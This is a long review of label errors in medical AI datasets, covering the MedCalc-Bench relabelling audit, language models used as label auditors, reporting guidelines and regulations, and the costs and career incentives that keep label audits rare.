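On average across the ten datasets, only 51% of the flagged labels that workers checked were wrong. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, 54 out of 275 were wrong. Many of the false alarms were unusual but correctly labelled pictures, such as an aeroplane seen from inside the cockpit. The software flags these pictures because the model gives their labels a low probability. For the same reason, a detection program would not be able to distinguish a small collapsed lung hidden behind a rib from a healthy lung wrongly labelled as collapsed, even if a CT scan had confirmed the collapse.

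Human uncertainty does not reliably predict which labels software will flag as wrong. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the label errors people recognised in CIFAR-10 did not match well with those that confident learning flagged.

Deleting every flagged case from a test set can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a model disagrees with the labels on 100 of 1,000 test cases, giving an accuracy of 90%. Software flags 60 of those 100 cases, of which 30 have wrong labels and 30 are hard cases with correct labels. If the remaining labels are all correct, the model has made 70 real mistakes, so its true accuracy is 93%. Deleting all 60 flagged cases leaves 40 disagreements in 940 cases, and accuracy rises to 95.7% because the team has removed 30 real mistakes along with the 30 wrong labels. The team would avoid this by having experts read the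 flagged cases and correcting only the labels they reject.

Using a model to find and correct wrong labels can also give similar models an advantage. On the ImageNet images with corrected labels, the correction moved the small network ResNet-18 from last place among 34 models to first, and the much larger NASNet from first to 29th. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more of the systematic label errors. But ResNet-50 had flagged those images and proposed the new labels, which gave other ResNet models an advantage. On the full test set, correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking.

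### The MedCalc-Bench audit

The most detailed use of AI models to check medical labels involves MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether language models can calculate medical scores. Each case has a patient note and a question, such as how high the patient's risk of bleeding is on a standard scale. The benchmark has 10,053 training cases and 1,047 test cases, covering 55 scores and formulas. An answer normally counts as correct if it is within 5% of the label.

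Language models had helped make those labels. GPT-3.5 matched notes to questions, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts from each note, and hand-written programs calculated the result. The benchmark's creators also reviewed the test cases by hand. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) still found many serious errors.

One question asked for a patient's anion gap, which rises when acid builds up in the blood, corrected for the protein albumin. From the blood tests, the uncorrected gap is 136 − 101 − 5 = 30, which is very high and fits a man with diabetes and severely acidic blood. The note gives no albumin level, so the corrected gap can't be calculated. GPT-4 had taken the haemoglobin value of 17.1 for albumin, an impossible level. The standard correction adds 2.5 for each unit of albumin below 4, so the label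 became

$$30 + 2.5 \times (4 - 17.1) = -2.75$$

Other errors came from the programs and from how questions were matched to notes. One program counted the same item twice in a coma score. One question required a sodium correction meant for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low.

In the first stage of the audit, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read each test case with its label and the facts and rules behind it, and could search the web for the right formula. The researchers counted a label as a likely error if Gemini marked it wrong in at least four of five runs. This flagged 279 labels (26.6%) across 40 of the 55 scores. A physician on the team picked seven flagged cases in their own specialty and agreed with the criticism in all seven.

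In the second stage, Gemini calculated each answer from the note and the question without seeing the original label. It could search, run code, and answer "unknown". The researchers again ran it five times and generally kept an answer if at least four runs agreed. This produced new labels for 887 of the 1,047 test cases. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than the tolerance and 66 were "unknown", a total of 286, or 27.3% of the test set. Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27% of the test labels are probably wrong or impossible to calculate.

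In the third stage, the researchers ranked the cases by how far the original and new labels differed and drew 50 from the list. Three physicians divided these up and worked out the answers themselves, in most cases without seeing either label. Their answers matched the new label in 37 cases (74%, 95% confidence interval 60% to 84%) and the original in 10 (20%, 11% to 33%).

In February 2026, four leading language models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% on the 887 cases against the original labels, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new ones. The original labels had probably affected published results as well. Ye and colleagues tried to reproduce the scores that Anthropic reported at the launch of Claude for Healthcare, and their results suggest that the company had used the original labels.

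Finally, the researchers trained two copies of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on the same 4,593 cases, one with the original labels and the other with Gemini's new ones. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each answer that matches the label. Both copies began with an accuracy of 28% on the physicians' 50 cases. Training on the original labels raised accuracy to 38.4%, while training on Gemini's better labels raised it to 51.9%, a difference of 13.5 percentage points.

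### How far the audit's figures can be trusted

The examples leave little doubt that many labels in MedCalc-Bench are wrong, but the true share could be lower than the reported "at least 27%". The physicians sided with the original label in 10 of the 50 disputed cases they reviewed. If that share held for all 286 disputed cases, about 229 labels would be wrong, or 22% of the test set. Errors among the other 761 cases would raise the total, but no physician checked a random sample of them. Those 761 include 160 cases on which Gemini's runs did not agree well enough to produce a label, and these may well be the hardest.

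The 74% and 20% do not apply to the whole benchmark either, because the 50 cases came from those with large disagreements. Only one physician worked on each case, so the study can't show how often two physicians would have agreed. The physicians' comments suggest that they might often have disagreed. Many notes follow a patient for weeks without making clear which day the score should refer to. Guidelines also change over time. To convert the painkiller methadone into an equivalent dose of morphine, older US guidance multiplied daily doses above 60 mg by 12, while current guidance multiplies by 4.7, so 70 mg of methadone converts to either 840 mg or 329 mg of morphine.

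Gemini carried out both automated stages, so the close match between 26.6% and 27.3% is weak confirmation. A vote among five runs of the same model removes occasional errors but not a consistent misreading of the scoring rule. If the tested models misread some notes in the same way as Gemini, these shared errors could also account for part of the 16 to 23 point increase, though the physicians' answers make it unlikely that they explain most of it.

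The 13.5-point gain from training has a narrow confidence interval, 10.6 to 16.6 points, but the interval appears to reflect variation between successive versions of the two models on the same 50 cases. The gain amounts to about seven cases, and another set of 50 might have given a different figure. The choice of label also mattered most in these cases. On all 887 cases, the gain was 8.7 points (71.4% against 62.6%), although that comparison used Gemini's labels as the standard, which favoured the copy trained on them. On three other medical tests, the gain was about one point. Better labels probably did help, but 13.5 points is too high an estimate for ordinary cases.

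The MedCalc-Bench team began publishing revised versions of the benchmark in November 2025. Ye and colleagues estimate that one of these versions replaced about 70% of the original test cases and annotations.

### AI models as auditors

An AI auditor's main advantage is that it can read every report in a dataset. Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, used GPT-5.4 to check CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans with report-derived labels for 18 findings. The model read 24,434 reports and assigned 439,812 labels, while radiologists checked about 2,000.

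GPT-5.4 agreed with 96.4% of the existing labels. For lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes), agreement was only 79.4%, with a kappa of 0.31, and this finding accounted for about 5,000 of the roughly 16,000 disagreements. The label's definition was part of the problem, since some scans had a positive label even though the report mentioned only nodes a few millimetres across. A program that compares labels with reports can therefore help auditors find badly defined labels as well as individual errors.

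Radiologists then checked a sample of the disputed labels against the reports. They agreed with GPT-5.4 in 91 of 99 cases for lymphadenopathy and in 72 of 97 for the other findings. In the remaining 25 of the 97, the existing label was right. If the sample was typical, automatically replacing all the disputed labels for the other findings would introduce about one new error for every three it corrected.

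These figures cover only disputed labels, but Yamagishi and colleagues also had radiologists label 100 randomly chosen reports in full. Average agreement with the radiologists' labels, measured by kappa, was 0.923 for the existing labels, 0.940 for GPT-5.4, and 0.951 for a majority vote of three language models. GPT-5.4 was only slightly better than the labels it was checking. All these comparisons used the reports, not the scans.

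Smaller language models can be bad at finding errors. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) tested 15 language models on pairs of clinical notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. The notes in each pair differed by one sentence, which contained a medical error in only one of them. The models saw each note separately and had to decide whether it contained an error. Tossing a coin for each note would get both right in 25% of pairs, and 13 of the 15 models did worse.

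Most of these models tended strongly towards one answer. A model that flags every note finds all the errors but never gets both notes in a pair right. On a balanced test, it still scores 0.67 on F1, a common summary of how many errors a program finds and how many of its flags are correct. A model that gets fewer than 25% of pairs right may still have some ability to detect errors, since one that flagged 90% of the wrong notes and 80% of the correct ones would get at most 20% of pairs right. But physicians using it for an audit would have to read nearly every note. The same model could flag too much in one language and too little in another. Often it cited the sentence that contained the error, then also flagged the version in which that sentence was correct.

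The largest models in the test had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and none was among the most capable now available. The results are therefore weak evidence of what the best current models can do. But hospitals that want to keep patient data on their own computers may well choose models of this size.

Stronger models can differ on why an answer is wrong. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, Anthropic's Claude Opus reviewed 253 wrong answers that AI models had given in Spanish exams for health professionals, and attributed 12 of them to a flawed question or answer key. Claude Sonnet, also from Anthropic, classified 231 of the same errors, and the agreement between the two models' classifications had a kappa of only 0.43. No clinician checked either set.

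Models can also check the rules used to assign labels, where one mistake may affect hundreds of cases. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* used Gemini and GPT models to review 28 recently updated cancer guidelines. Among other problems, the models found mistakes in the formula for the Sokal score, which estimates risk in a form of leukaemia. These mistakes could have put a high-risk patient in the low-risk group. If developers had used that formula to calculate labels, checking each patient's data would not have revealed the problem.

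The most serious weakness of AI auditors is that they can share errors with the program that made the labels. Language models now produce many report-derived labels, and a second model may misread the same phrase in the same way. Using a model from another developer and hiding the existing label from it should reduce this risk, but models trained on similar text can still make similar mistakes. The auditor can also share errors with the model under test. If Gemini corrects a test set and a later version of Gemini is evaluated on it, some of the later version's mistakes may count as correct answers. Both risks are further reasons for people to check a random sample of the labels the auditor accepted.

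People should also decide the disputed cases. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, a junior radiologist marked errors first, language models suggested others, and a senior radiologist could reject any suggestion. Before relying on a model's suggestions, a team can test it on correct and wrong versions of cases from its own dataset, matched in pairs like Zhang and Beheshti's. If the model flags the correct versions about as often as the wrong ones, its flags are no better than a random selection.

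## What do studies report about their labels, and what do guidelines and regulators ask?

In the fields that reviewers have checked, medical AI papers usually say who labelled the data, but many don't say how well those annotators agreed. Recent reviews did not count how many papers estimate the share of wrong labels, so that number is unclear. The main reporting guidelines don't ask for such an estimate, and the legal rules that come closest to doing so apply to products, not research papers.

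A study can report who its annotators were and how well they agreed without showing how many labels are wrong. In the study by Fytas and colleagues, two Cambridge radiologists agreed almost perfectly about what the X-ray reports described, but their labels were a poor match for the X-rays themselves.

### Cervical smears

*Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology* (Sultana, Condorovici and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of 28 datasets used to train or test AI on cervical smears, in which specialists look for abnormal cells under a microscope. The documentation gave the annotators' qualifications for 27 datasets (96.4%) and their number for 21. For 24 datasets, it also stated what the labels were based on: a consensus of several experts for 14, a single expert's reading for five, and a biopsy for three. The labels in the other two came from earlier public datasets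 and were not re-evaluated.

Sultana and colleagues count four of 28 datasets (14.3%) as reporting a quantitative measure of agreement, but only two of the four report how much annotators agreed. In one, 16 screeners reached Fleiss' kappas between 0.568 and 0.861. In the other, annotators agreed on 94% of cases when they only had to separate normal from abnormal, and on 74% when they used all eight standard categories. The third dataset included only images on which the annotators agreed completely, which is a selection rule that also removes the hard images. The figure for the fourth is the amount of overlap at which the creators merged two annotators' boxes into one. A strict count is therefore 2 of 28 datasets (7%).

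The papers on eight more datasets mention a consensus or review process but don't report how many disagreements it settled. There could easily be many in this field, since Sultana and colleagues cite research in which even experienced specialists typically had kappas between 0.2 and 0.5 for the borderline categories.

The 28 datasets came mostly from three earlier reviews, so they are not a random sample. Even in a random sample, 4 out of 28 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 6% to 31%. Some dataset creators may also have measured agreement but left the result out of the paper.

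The gaps matter more than the small sample suggests, because one dataset can supply labels to many studies. SIPaKMeD, which has 4,049 images of single cells, is among the most widely used datasets in the field, and its documentation does not mention agreement between annotators. A team that tests a model on it can't report agreement unless it has some of the images labelled again.

### Diagnosis codes

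*Artificial intelligence for automated ICD-10 coding* (Tangudomkit, Chairat and Chaichulee, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of software that assigns standard diagnosis codes to hospital notes. It found "multi-level quality assurance" of the labels in one study (4.2%). The other 23 may still have checked their labels.

The review used four ratings for label quality. The highest was for labels that experts had reviewed, and the second-highest was for multi-level quality assurance. The other two were for labels that were only partly verified or were assigned automatically, and for papers that did not describe label quality. The review doesn't list each study's rating, but readers can work it out from the published scores.

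| Rating for label quality | Studies |
|---|---|
| Expert-reviewed | 11 |
| Multi-level quality assurance | 1 |
| Partly verified or assigned automatically | 11 |
| Not reported | 1 |

So half of the studies had labels that experts had reviewed or that had passed several checks. That is much better than 4.2%, but it isn't evidence of audits, because a study could get the highest rating without saying how many labels the experts had changed. One author did the scoring and consulted the other two on borderline cases, so someone else might have scored some studies differently.

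Reporting also varies between fields. Of the 44 dental studies that Alkhattab and Bokhary reviewed, 17 (39%) reported a measure of agreement, a much higher share than among the smear datasets. A single figure for "medical AI" would therefore depend on which specialties a reviewer included.

### A comparison from language research

Papers outside medicine also often omit details about annotation. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,603 natural language processing papers published between 2018 and 2025, covering 2,667 annotation tasks. The papers reported the annotators' expertise for 86.5% of tasks, but their training status for only 18.7%, and released the instructions for 34.1%. The survey also lists agreement values among the details that papers often leave out. In medicine, Rädsch and colleagues found no instructions for 76% of competition tasks.

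Papers that built a new dataset documented their annotation better than papers that used human judgements to evaluate a model. Readers who want to know whether a model works need good documentation more in the evaluation papers, because the published score depends on those judgements. There may be a similar pattern in smear datasets. Sultana and colleagues looked for 16 details and found an average of 12.3 for public datasets and 10.5 for private ones, which researchers usually describe only in the methods section of a paper about a model.

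This survey is far larger than the medical reviews, but an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the papers. The team first tested several models on 72 tasks that people had already coded. Gemini's answers agreed with the final human ones with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.606, while two people working independently reached 0.585. Both figures are moderate, so the totals are more trustworthy than the entry for any one paper. The team found the papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "manual annotation". Papers that mention annotation there probably describe it better than most, which would make the percentages too high for the whole field.

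### What the reporting guidelines ask for

A reporting guideline lists what a paper should state, so it can require researchers to say whether they carried out an audit, but not to carry one out. Three of these guidelines cover most clinical AI studies: CLAIM for medical imaging, TRIPOD+AI for models that predict a diagnosis or a future outcome, and STARD-AI for studies of diagnostic accuracy.

*Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* has the most detailed requirements on labels. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024) published the current version after two rounds of voting by 72 panel members. Five of its 44 items concern the reference standard. Authors should explain why they chose it and describe how they obtained it in enough detail for others to repeat the work. They should report the number of annotators, their qualifications, and the training and instructions they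 received. If software extracted the labels from written reports, they should explain how. The update also advises against the term "ground truth", because a medical label may be uncertain.

CLAIM includes an item called "Measures of inter- and intrarater variability", meaning differences between annotators and between one annotator's repeated answers. The item is less demanding than its title suggests, because authors are asked in the explanation to describe their methods to measure variability, reduce it "and/or" resolve discrepancies. An author could reasonably tick it after writing that a senior radiologist settled all disagreements, without giving a kappa. The eight smear datasets that mentioned a consensus process but gave no figure for agreement might well pass.

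CLAIM asks for the "potential errors, biases, and limitations" of the reference standard, which is the closest any of the three checklists comes to asking for a label audit. An author who had audited 400 labels would naturally report the result here, but a sentence saying that report-derived labels can contain errors would also satisfy the item.

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) calls the label the "outcome". Its checklist of 27 main items asks researchers to define the outcome and say how and when they assessed it. If this took judgement, they should describe the assessors' qualifications and demographic characteristics. They should also report any steps to blind the assessment. None of the items mentions agreement between assessors or a label error rate. Researchers have to describe any "quality checking" of the data, which would cover an audit but also a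 search for duplicate records.

TRIPOD+AI addresses differences between patient groups more than CLAIM does, asking whether the method of assessing the outcome was consistent across sociodemographic groups. The question is useful, but researchers who applied the 15 mm heart-wall threshold to both sexes could truthfully answer yes, even if their labels missed a larger share of women with the disease than of men.

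*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, September 2025) is the newest of the three. Its checklist has an item on who annotated the data, what experience they had, and whether they did so during normal care or afterwards. Researchers are also asked to describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to replicate it, explain why they chose it, and report whether its assessors could see the AI's answers. As with TRIPOD+AI, no item covers how well annotators agreed or how many labels are wrong.

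Some of its other items would still expose label problems. Authors must say how they handled indeterminate results, which made a large difference in the Hungarian knee experiment. They must also report the time between the AI test and the reference standard. This item would have raised doubts about the hospital-code labels that Bui and colleagues traced, because some of the X-rays were taken years before or after the admission that supplied the code. Finally, authors must publish a table of the AI's results against the reference standard, which readers would need to correct the results for known label errors.

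| Guideline | How were the labels made? | How well did annotators agree? | How many labels are wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM (2024) | Yes, in detail | Partly: methods for measuring, reducing or resolving differences | No, only potential errors |
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Yes | No | No, only any quality checks |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Yes | No | No |

A study could follow CLAIM faithfully without telling readers how inaccurate its labels are. Suppose a team trains a model on the MIMIC-CXR labels for an enlarged heart. It names the CheXpert labeller as the source, describes how the program searches reports, says how it counted uncertain findings, and notes that reports may omit some findings. Because no person assigned the labels, it marks the item on variability between annotators "not applicable", which the 2024 version allows. In the X-rays that Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues audited, these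 labels missed nearly 99% of the enlarged hearts, but the team could answer every label item the same way if they had missed only 5%.

### Judging a study's risk of bias

Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) designed PROBAST+AI for people who assess other researchers' prediction models, such as systematic reviewers, journal editors and hospital buyers. The assessor answers 16 questions about how a team developed its model and 18 about how the team evaluated it. The questions fall into four areas, and labels come under "outcome".

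An assessor can therefore mark a study down for poor labels, which a reporting checklist doesn't allow. Moons and colleagues also note that bias can make a model look better or worse than it is, and wrong labels can affect a published score in either direction. However, the assessor is judging the risk of bias from what the paper discloses, and can't estimate how many labels are wrong from a statement such as "two radiologists labelled the images".

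### Other guidance in radiology

In *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*, Ochman, Korbaś and colleagues (2026) searched five databases in October 2025 and found 16 checklists, position statements and similar documents specific to medical imaging. Thirteen of them ask for a definition of the reference standard or a description of the annotation. The count doesn't show how many of the 13 ask for a measurement of agreement, because it doesn't separate those requests from requests to define the reference standard.

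A few guidelines go beyond CLAIM on some points. RIDGE, a checklist for programs that outline organs or tumours, specifies that several experts should be involved and that authors should describe how they resolved disagreements. A Canadian framework for evaluating AI products recommends either a consensus of several experts or a check against clinical and pathological outcomes.

CLEARR-AI comes closest to recommending an audit. Ochman and colleagues discuss it for comparison but do not count it among the 16. It deals specifically with annotated sets of medical images, and recommends that teams report how they adjudicated or verified the experts' annotations and what quality-control procedures they applied to the finished dataset. A label audit would be an obvious way to meet that last recommendation.

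### Do authors follow the guidelines?

The first version of CLAIM appeared in March 2020, and early checks against it found large gaps in reporting. *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies* compared it with 186 studies that used neural networks to diagnose cancer from scans. Only 25% defined their reference standard to CLAIM's criteria, and 3% explained why they chose it. *Assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) reporting methodology in glioma MRI studies* scored papers on brain tumours published between 2018 and 2021. The average score was 20 out of 42, and the description of the reference standard was among the weak areas.

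Many of these papers were probably written before the checklist existed, so the scores are poor evidence that authors ignore it. The scores also measure the quality of the reporting, not of the labels. In the cancer review, half of the studies used a strong reference standard, such as biopsy or patient follow-up, but hardly any studies explained their choice of standard.

More recent scores can be higher. In July 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis* reported average compliance of 73.3%, ranging from 67.5% to 82.5%, for studies of inflammation around dental implants. Readers can learn little about labels from such a total, though, because only five of CLAIM's 44 current items concern the reference standard. A paper could skip all five and still score 89%.

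Compliance scores can be unreliable because assessors disagree, as annotators do about medical labels. *AID-RT*, a proposal for documenting AI in radiotherapy, cites an experiment in which six researchers independently scored ten papers with TRIPOD and PROBAST and agreed no better than chance. The experiment was small, but it suggests that a compliance score from one assessor should be treated with the same caution as a label from one reader. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline*, by de Kanter, Kaul and colleagues, presents an updated tool for scoring papers against the current checklist, which may make assessments more consistent.

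The best evidence from medicine on whether introducing a checklist changes what authors write concerns the original STARD checklist, which applies to any diagnostic test. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* compared 39 articles from 2015 with 27 from 2019, after the journal *Radiology* had made the checklist compulsory. The share that stated the study's objectives and hypotheses as STARD requires rose from 31% to 59%, and the share that said how patients were selected (consecutively, at random or for convenience) rose from 56% to 93%. Other items barely changed. For example, the share that reported eligibility criteria went from 82% to 85%.

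The gains on some items are large, but there was no comparison with journals that left the checklist optional, and reporting may have been improving anyway. This seems to have happened in language research, where a group of major conferences introduced a checklist in 2022 that included questions about annotation. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that reporting had been improving since 2018, rose only modestly in 2022, and then improved more slowly than before. They suggest that the checklist may have recorded habits that were already spreading.

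If a compulsory checklist changes what authors report, it will presumably do so only for the items it contains. With better compliance with STARD-AI or TRIPOD+AI, readers would learn more about who made the labels but not about the labels' error rates, which neither checklist includes.

### What the FDA asks for

Regulators can ask companies for evidence that a journal would not request. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on what companies should submit when seeking permission to market a medical device that uses AI.

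The FDA's draft recommends that a company explain how it established the reference standard, how much uncertainty that standard involves, and what it did with cases for which the standard gave an unclear answer or none. If the standard came from clinicians' judgements, the company should also describe the protocol they followed and how it combined or adjudicated their answers. It should assess how much the clinicians varied, both from one another and between repeated readings by the same person.

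The FDA draft goes further than the three research checklists. CLAIM accepts a description of how a team handled disagreement, whereas the draft calls for an assessment of how large the disagreement was. The draft's request to describe uncertainty is broader. A company might respond with a kappa statistic, but a label audit would be a better response.

A final version may word these requests differently. Both draft and final FDA guidance give recommendations, and a company may take another approach if it meets the underlying legal requirements. A company that leaves out the information still risks delay from reviewers' questions.

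### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, covers the data used to train, validate and test "high-risk" systems. These include AI-based medical devices that EU device law requires an independent body to assess before sale. Developers must have suitable procedures for preparing their data, including labelling. The datasets must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors" in view of their intended purpose.

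Of all these documents, the Act comes closest to regulating label errors themselves, but it sets no maximum error rate and prescribes no way to measure one. A developer who corrected only the labels flagged by a program such as Cleanlab would have a weak argument that nothing more was possible, unless they had also checked a random sample of the unflagged labels. Article 10 doesn't require an audit, but an audit would be good evidence that a developer had complied.

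When the Act passed in 2024, these requirements were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. The date that applies to manufacturers depends on whether and in what form the proposal was adopted.

### Research that the rules don't reach

The FDA guidance concerns applications to sell a device, and the AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A university team that trains a model on public X-rays and publishes the result has to satisfy its journal and its ethics committee, but it doesn't have to follow either of these sets of rules. Most published models remain at the research stage. Of the 24 coding studies that Tangudomkit and colleagues reviewed, 21 had not gone beyond research, three had reached pilot testing and none had reached routine use.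 Some coding software might not count as a medical device even if a company sold it.

Neither set of rules makes the creators of a dataset responsible for label quality if they only publish it for research, but the rules can still affect research datasets indirectly. A company that trains a product on a public dataset is responsible for the quality of the labels, even though it had no part in making them. If regulators start to press companies on label quality, companies should come to prefer datasets with a published audit.

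## Why are label audits still rare, and how strong are the reasons?

Nothing requires university teams to audit their labels, and few seem to do so voluntarily. Some researchers doubt that a true label exists, and others expect robust training methods to compensate for the errors. Audits are also hard in practice because experts are expensive, researchers advance their careers through other work, results on corrected labels can't be compared directly with older ones, and outside researchers may lack the records they need.

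### What an audit costs

*Challenges and Opportunities in Cytopathology Artificial Intelligence* attributes the shortage of good cell-image datasets partly to specialists' time being scarce and expensive. That is a serious objection to relabelling a whole dataset. If two readers each spend two minutes on every image, 100,000 X-rays take about 6,700 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work for one person. Rafferty and Rajan call large-scale relabelling impractical, which is true for most teams.

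An audit needs only a sample, though. At the same pace, 400 X-rays take 27 hours. If the readers disagree on 40 and three people discuss each one for five minutes, that adds 10 hours of their combined time.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put radiologists' average wage at $170.17 an hour in May 2023, and *radiologist pay by state* in Becker's Hospital Review gives a later figure of $172.99. At about $170 an hour, the 37 hours cost $6,200, compared with $1.1 million for two readings of all 100,000 X-rays. The real cost to a hospital is higher, because wages don't include overheads or the value of the patients' scans that the radiologists could have read instead.

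Two minutes per X-ray is a reasonable assumption. Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, timed three radiologists who each wrote reports on 50 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. Without AI help, they averaged 114 seconds per report, with individual averages from 72 to 143 seconds. The timing ran from the first keystroke to the last, so it excluded any time spent looking at the image beforehand. But an auditor who only has to say whether the heart is enlarged doesn't need to write a report.

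The assumption about sample size is weaker. In the earlier invented example, checking 200 positive and 200 negative labels gave a range of 47% to 85% for label sensitivity, and checking 2,000 negatives narrowed the range to 62% to 75%. With two readers and the same share of disputed cases, the larger audit takes about 200 hours and costs $34,000. That is a lot for a doctoral student with no budget, but little compared with the cost of most clinical research.

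Prices also depend on who does the work and where. *MedFabric* (2026), which studies made-up claims in medical text, paid US annotators with biomedical training $50 an hour. *BanTMedQA* (2026) paid physicians 360 to 450 taka an hour, about three to four US dollars, to write and rate answers to medical questions in Bangla. That is 4% to 30% more than a newly hired government physician earns in Bangladesh. Neither group was reading X-rays, so these rates can't simply replace the radiologists' wage, but a budget based on US salaries would be far too high for some teams.

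### Where a sample is still expensive

Other kinds of scan can take much longer to read than X-rays. Consultants in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* needed 81 seconds per mammogram. Readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* averaged 179 seconds per scan of the brain's arteries. Radiologists in *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* spent 5.3 minutes per CT scan for blood clots in the lungs. For lung cancer screening by CT, *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection* cites a median of 10 minutes in clinical practice, although readers in two experiments took less than three. The table applies these times to 400 cases and two readers, before any adjudication.

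| Images | Time per reading | Total hours | Cost at $170 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 81 seconds | 18 | $3,100 |
| Chest X-rays | 114 seconds | 25 | $4,300 |
| Scans of the brain's arteries | 179 seconds | 40 | $6,800 |
| CT for clots in the lungs | 5.3 minutes | 70 | $11,900 |
| CT for lung cancer screening | 10 minutes | 133 | $22,700 |

An audit budget should use the average annotation time rather than the median, because a few cases can take much longer than the rest. In *On the construction of a large-scale database*, Jabbarpour, Moulton and colleagues (2025) had nuclear medicine specialists outline defects on 1,500 lung scans while software recorded the time. Half the scans took less than 1.7 minutes each, but a minority took so long that the average was 3.5 minutes. The researchers had excluded some of the longest times as outliers, so even 3.5 minutes may be too low.

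Outlines take the most time. *CSRefiner* estimates that outlining the cells in one 256-by-256-pixel square of a pathology slide takes about 15 minutes. A whole slide would take about ten days, which the paper's other figures show are 24-hour days, equal to 30 eight-hour working days. *An Iterative, Pathologist-in-the-Loop Workflow for Generation of Clinical-Grade Synthetic Pathology Images* estimated that labelling a collection of pancreatic tumours tile by tile would take more than 7,100 hours. The team instead roughly marked the tumour region on each slide, which took about 20 hours.

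An auditor can avoid most of this work by sampling parts of slides. One hundred small squares, drawn at random from as many patients as possible, would take each reader 25 hours. AI suggestions can speed up the outlining, and in *MiroSCOPE*, another pathology project, they saved an estimated 76 minutes per image. But a reader who starts from an AI outline may accept its mistakes, so it makes sense for readers to outline some of the sample from scratch.

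Labels for rare diseases are harder to audit. Suppose 100 of 100,000 negative labels are missed cases. To find about 20 of them by random sampling, two readers would have to check 20,000 images each, which would take more than 1,300 hours. A model could help by ranking the negatives by how likely they are to be missed cases. If half of the missed cases are among the top 1,000 images, the readers would find about 20 by checking 400 of those 1,000.

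This would show that the labels miss about 50 cases in that group, but it wouldn't measure errors in the other 99,000 images. If the readers check 400 of those and find no errors, up to 0.75% of the 99,000 could still be wrong, or about 740 missed cases. So for a very rare disease, a cheap audit can prove that the labels are bad, but finding no errors doesn't prove that they are good.

### Finding the readers

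Even a team with money may struggle to find experts who will finish the job. For *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, four radiologists signed up to label 332 X-rays, but only two contributed more than five annotations. Jabbarpour and colleagues started with eight trainee specialists and dropped five because of unsatisfactory work or scheduling conflicts. Each trainee first worked through a training set of 49 patients, then a second set of 49 to check their performance. An audit budget based only on the final readings would leave out this preparation.

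Ye and colleagues write that "GPU hours are elastic; physician hours are not," so their physicians reviewed only 50 disputed cases from MedCalc-Bench. Adding 50 random cases from the rest would have doubled the work, whereas checking the entire test set would have multiplied it by about 20.

One solution is to divide the work among more people. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, 17 radiologists chose how many X-rays to review, up to 300 each. They completed three reviews for each of 1,000 X-rays, an average of 176 reviews per person. At two minutes a case, that is about six hours each. But few teams can recruit 17 chest radiologists, and this project had the support of a professional society.

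Cheap automated labelling may make audits look more expensive by comparison. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* estimates that labelling 4,200 radiology reports by hand would have taken 63 to 126 hours, and that GPT-5.3 could do it for about $76. A team used to such prices may be reluctant to spend several thousand dollars checking the labels, even though the check would have cost about the same when people did the labelling.

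### Careers and reputations

For *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people in India, the United States and parts of Africa who built AI systems for fields such as health and farming. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a neglected problem with the data caused trouble later in the project. Many described data work as slow and poorly rewarded compared with building models.

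The interviews explain why people might neglect labels, but they don't measure how often medical researchers do, and much has changed since 2021. The later evidence is indirect. Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues published an audit of MIMIC-CXR as a standalone study, which suggests that such work can now be published. But they had no external funding and relied on the radiology team at SURA, their institution in Medellín, Colombia, to relabel 14,200 examinations. At two minutes each, reading them all once would take 473 hours, which a research group without its own radiologists could hardly have managed.

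Reputation also deters researchers from auditing their own datasets, because an audit is more likely to lower other people's confidence in the data than to raise it. If one dataset has a published error rate of 6% and its rival has no published rate, a careless reader may prefer the rival. Outsiders don't have this problem, and they have done most of the critical audits of public medical datasets. There are exceptions, such as Bosma and colleagues, who tested the labels of their own DRAGON benchmark and published the three weak results.

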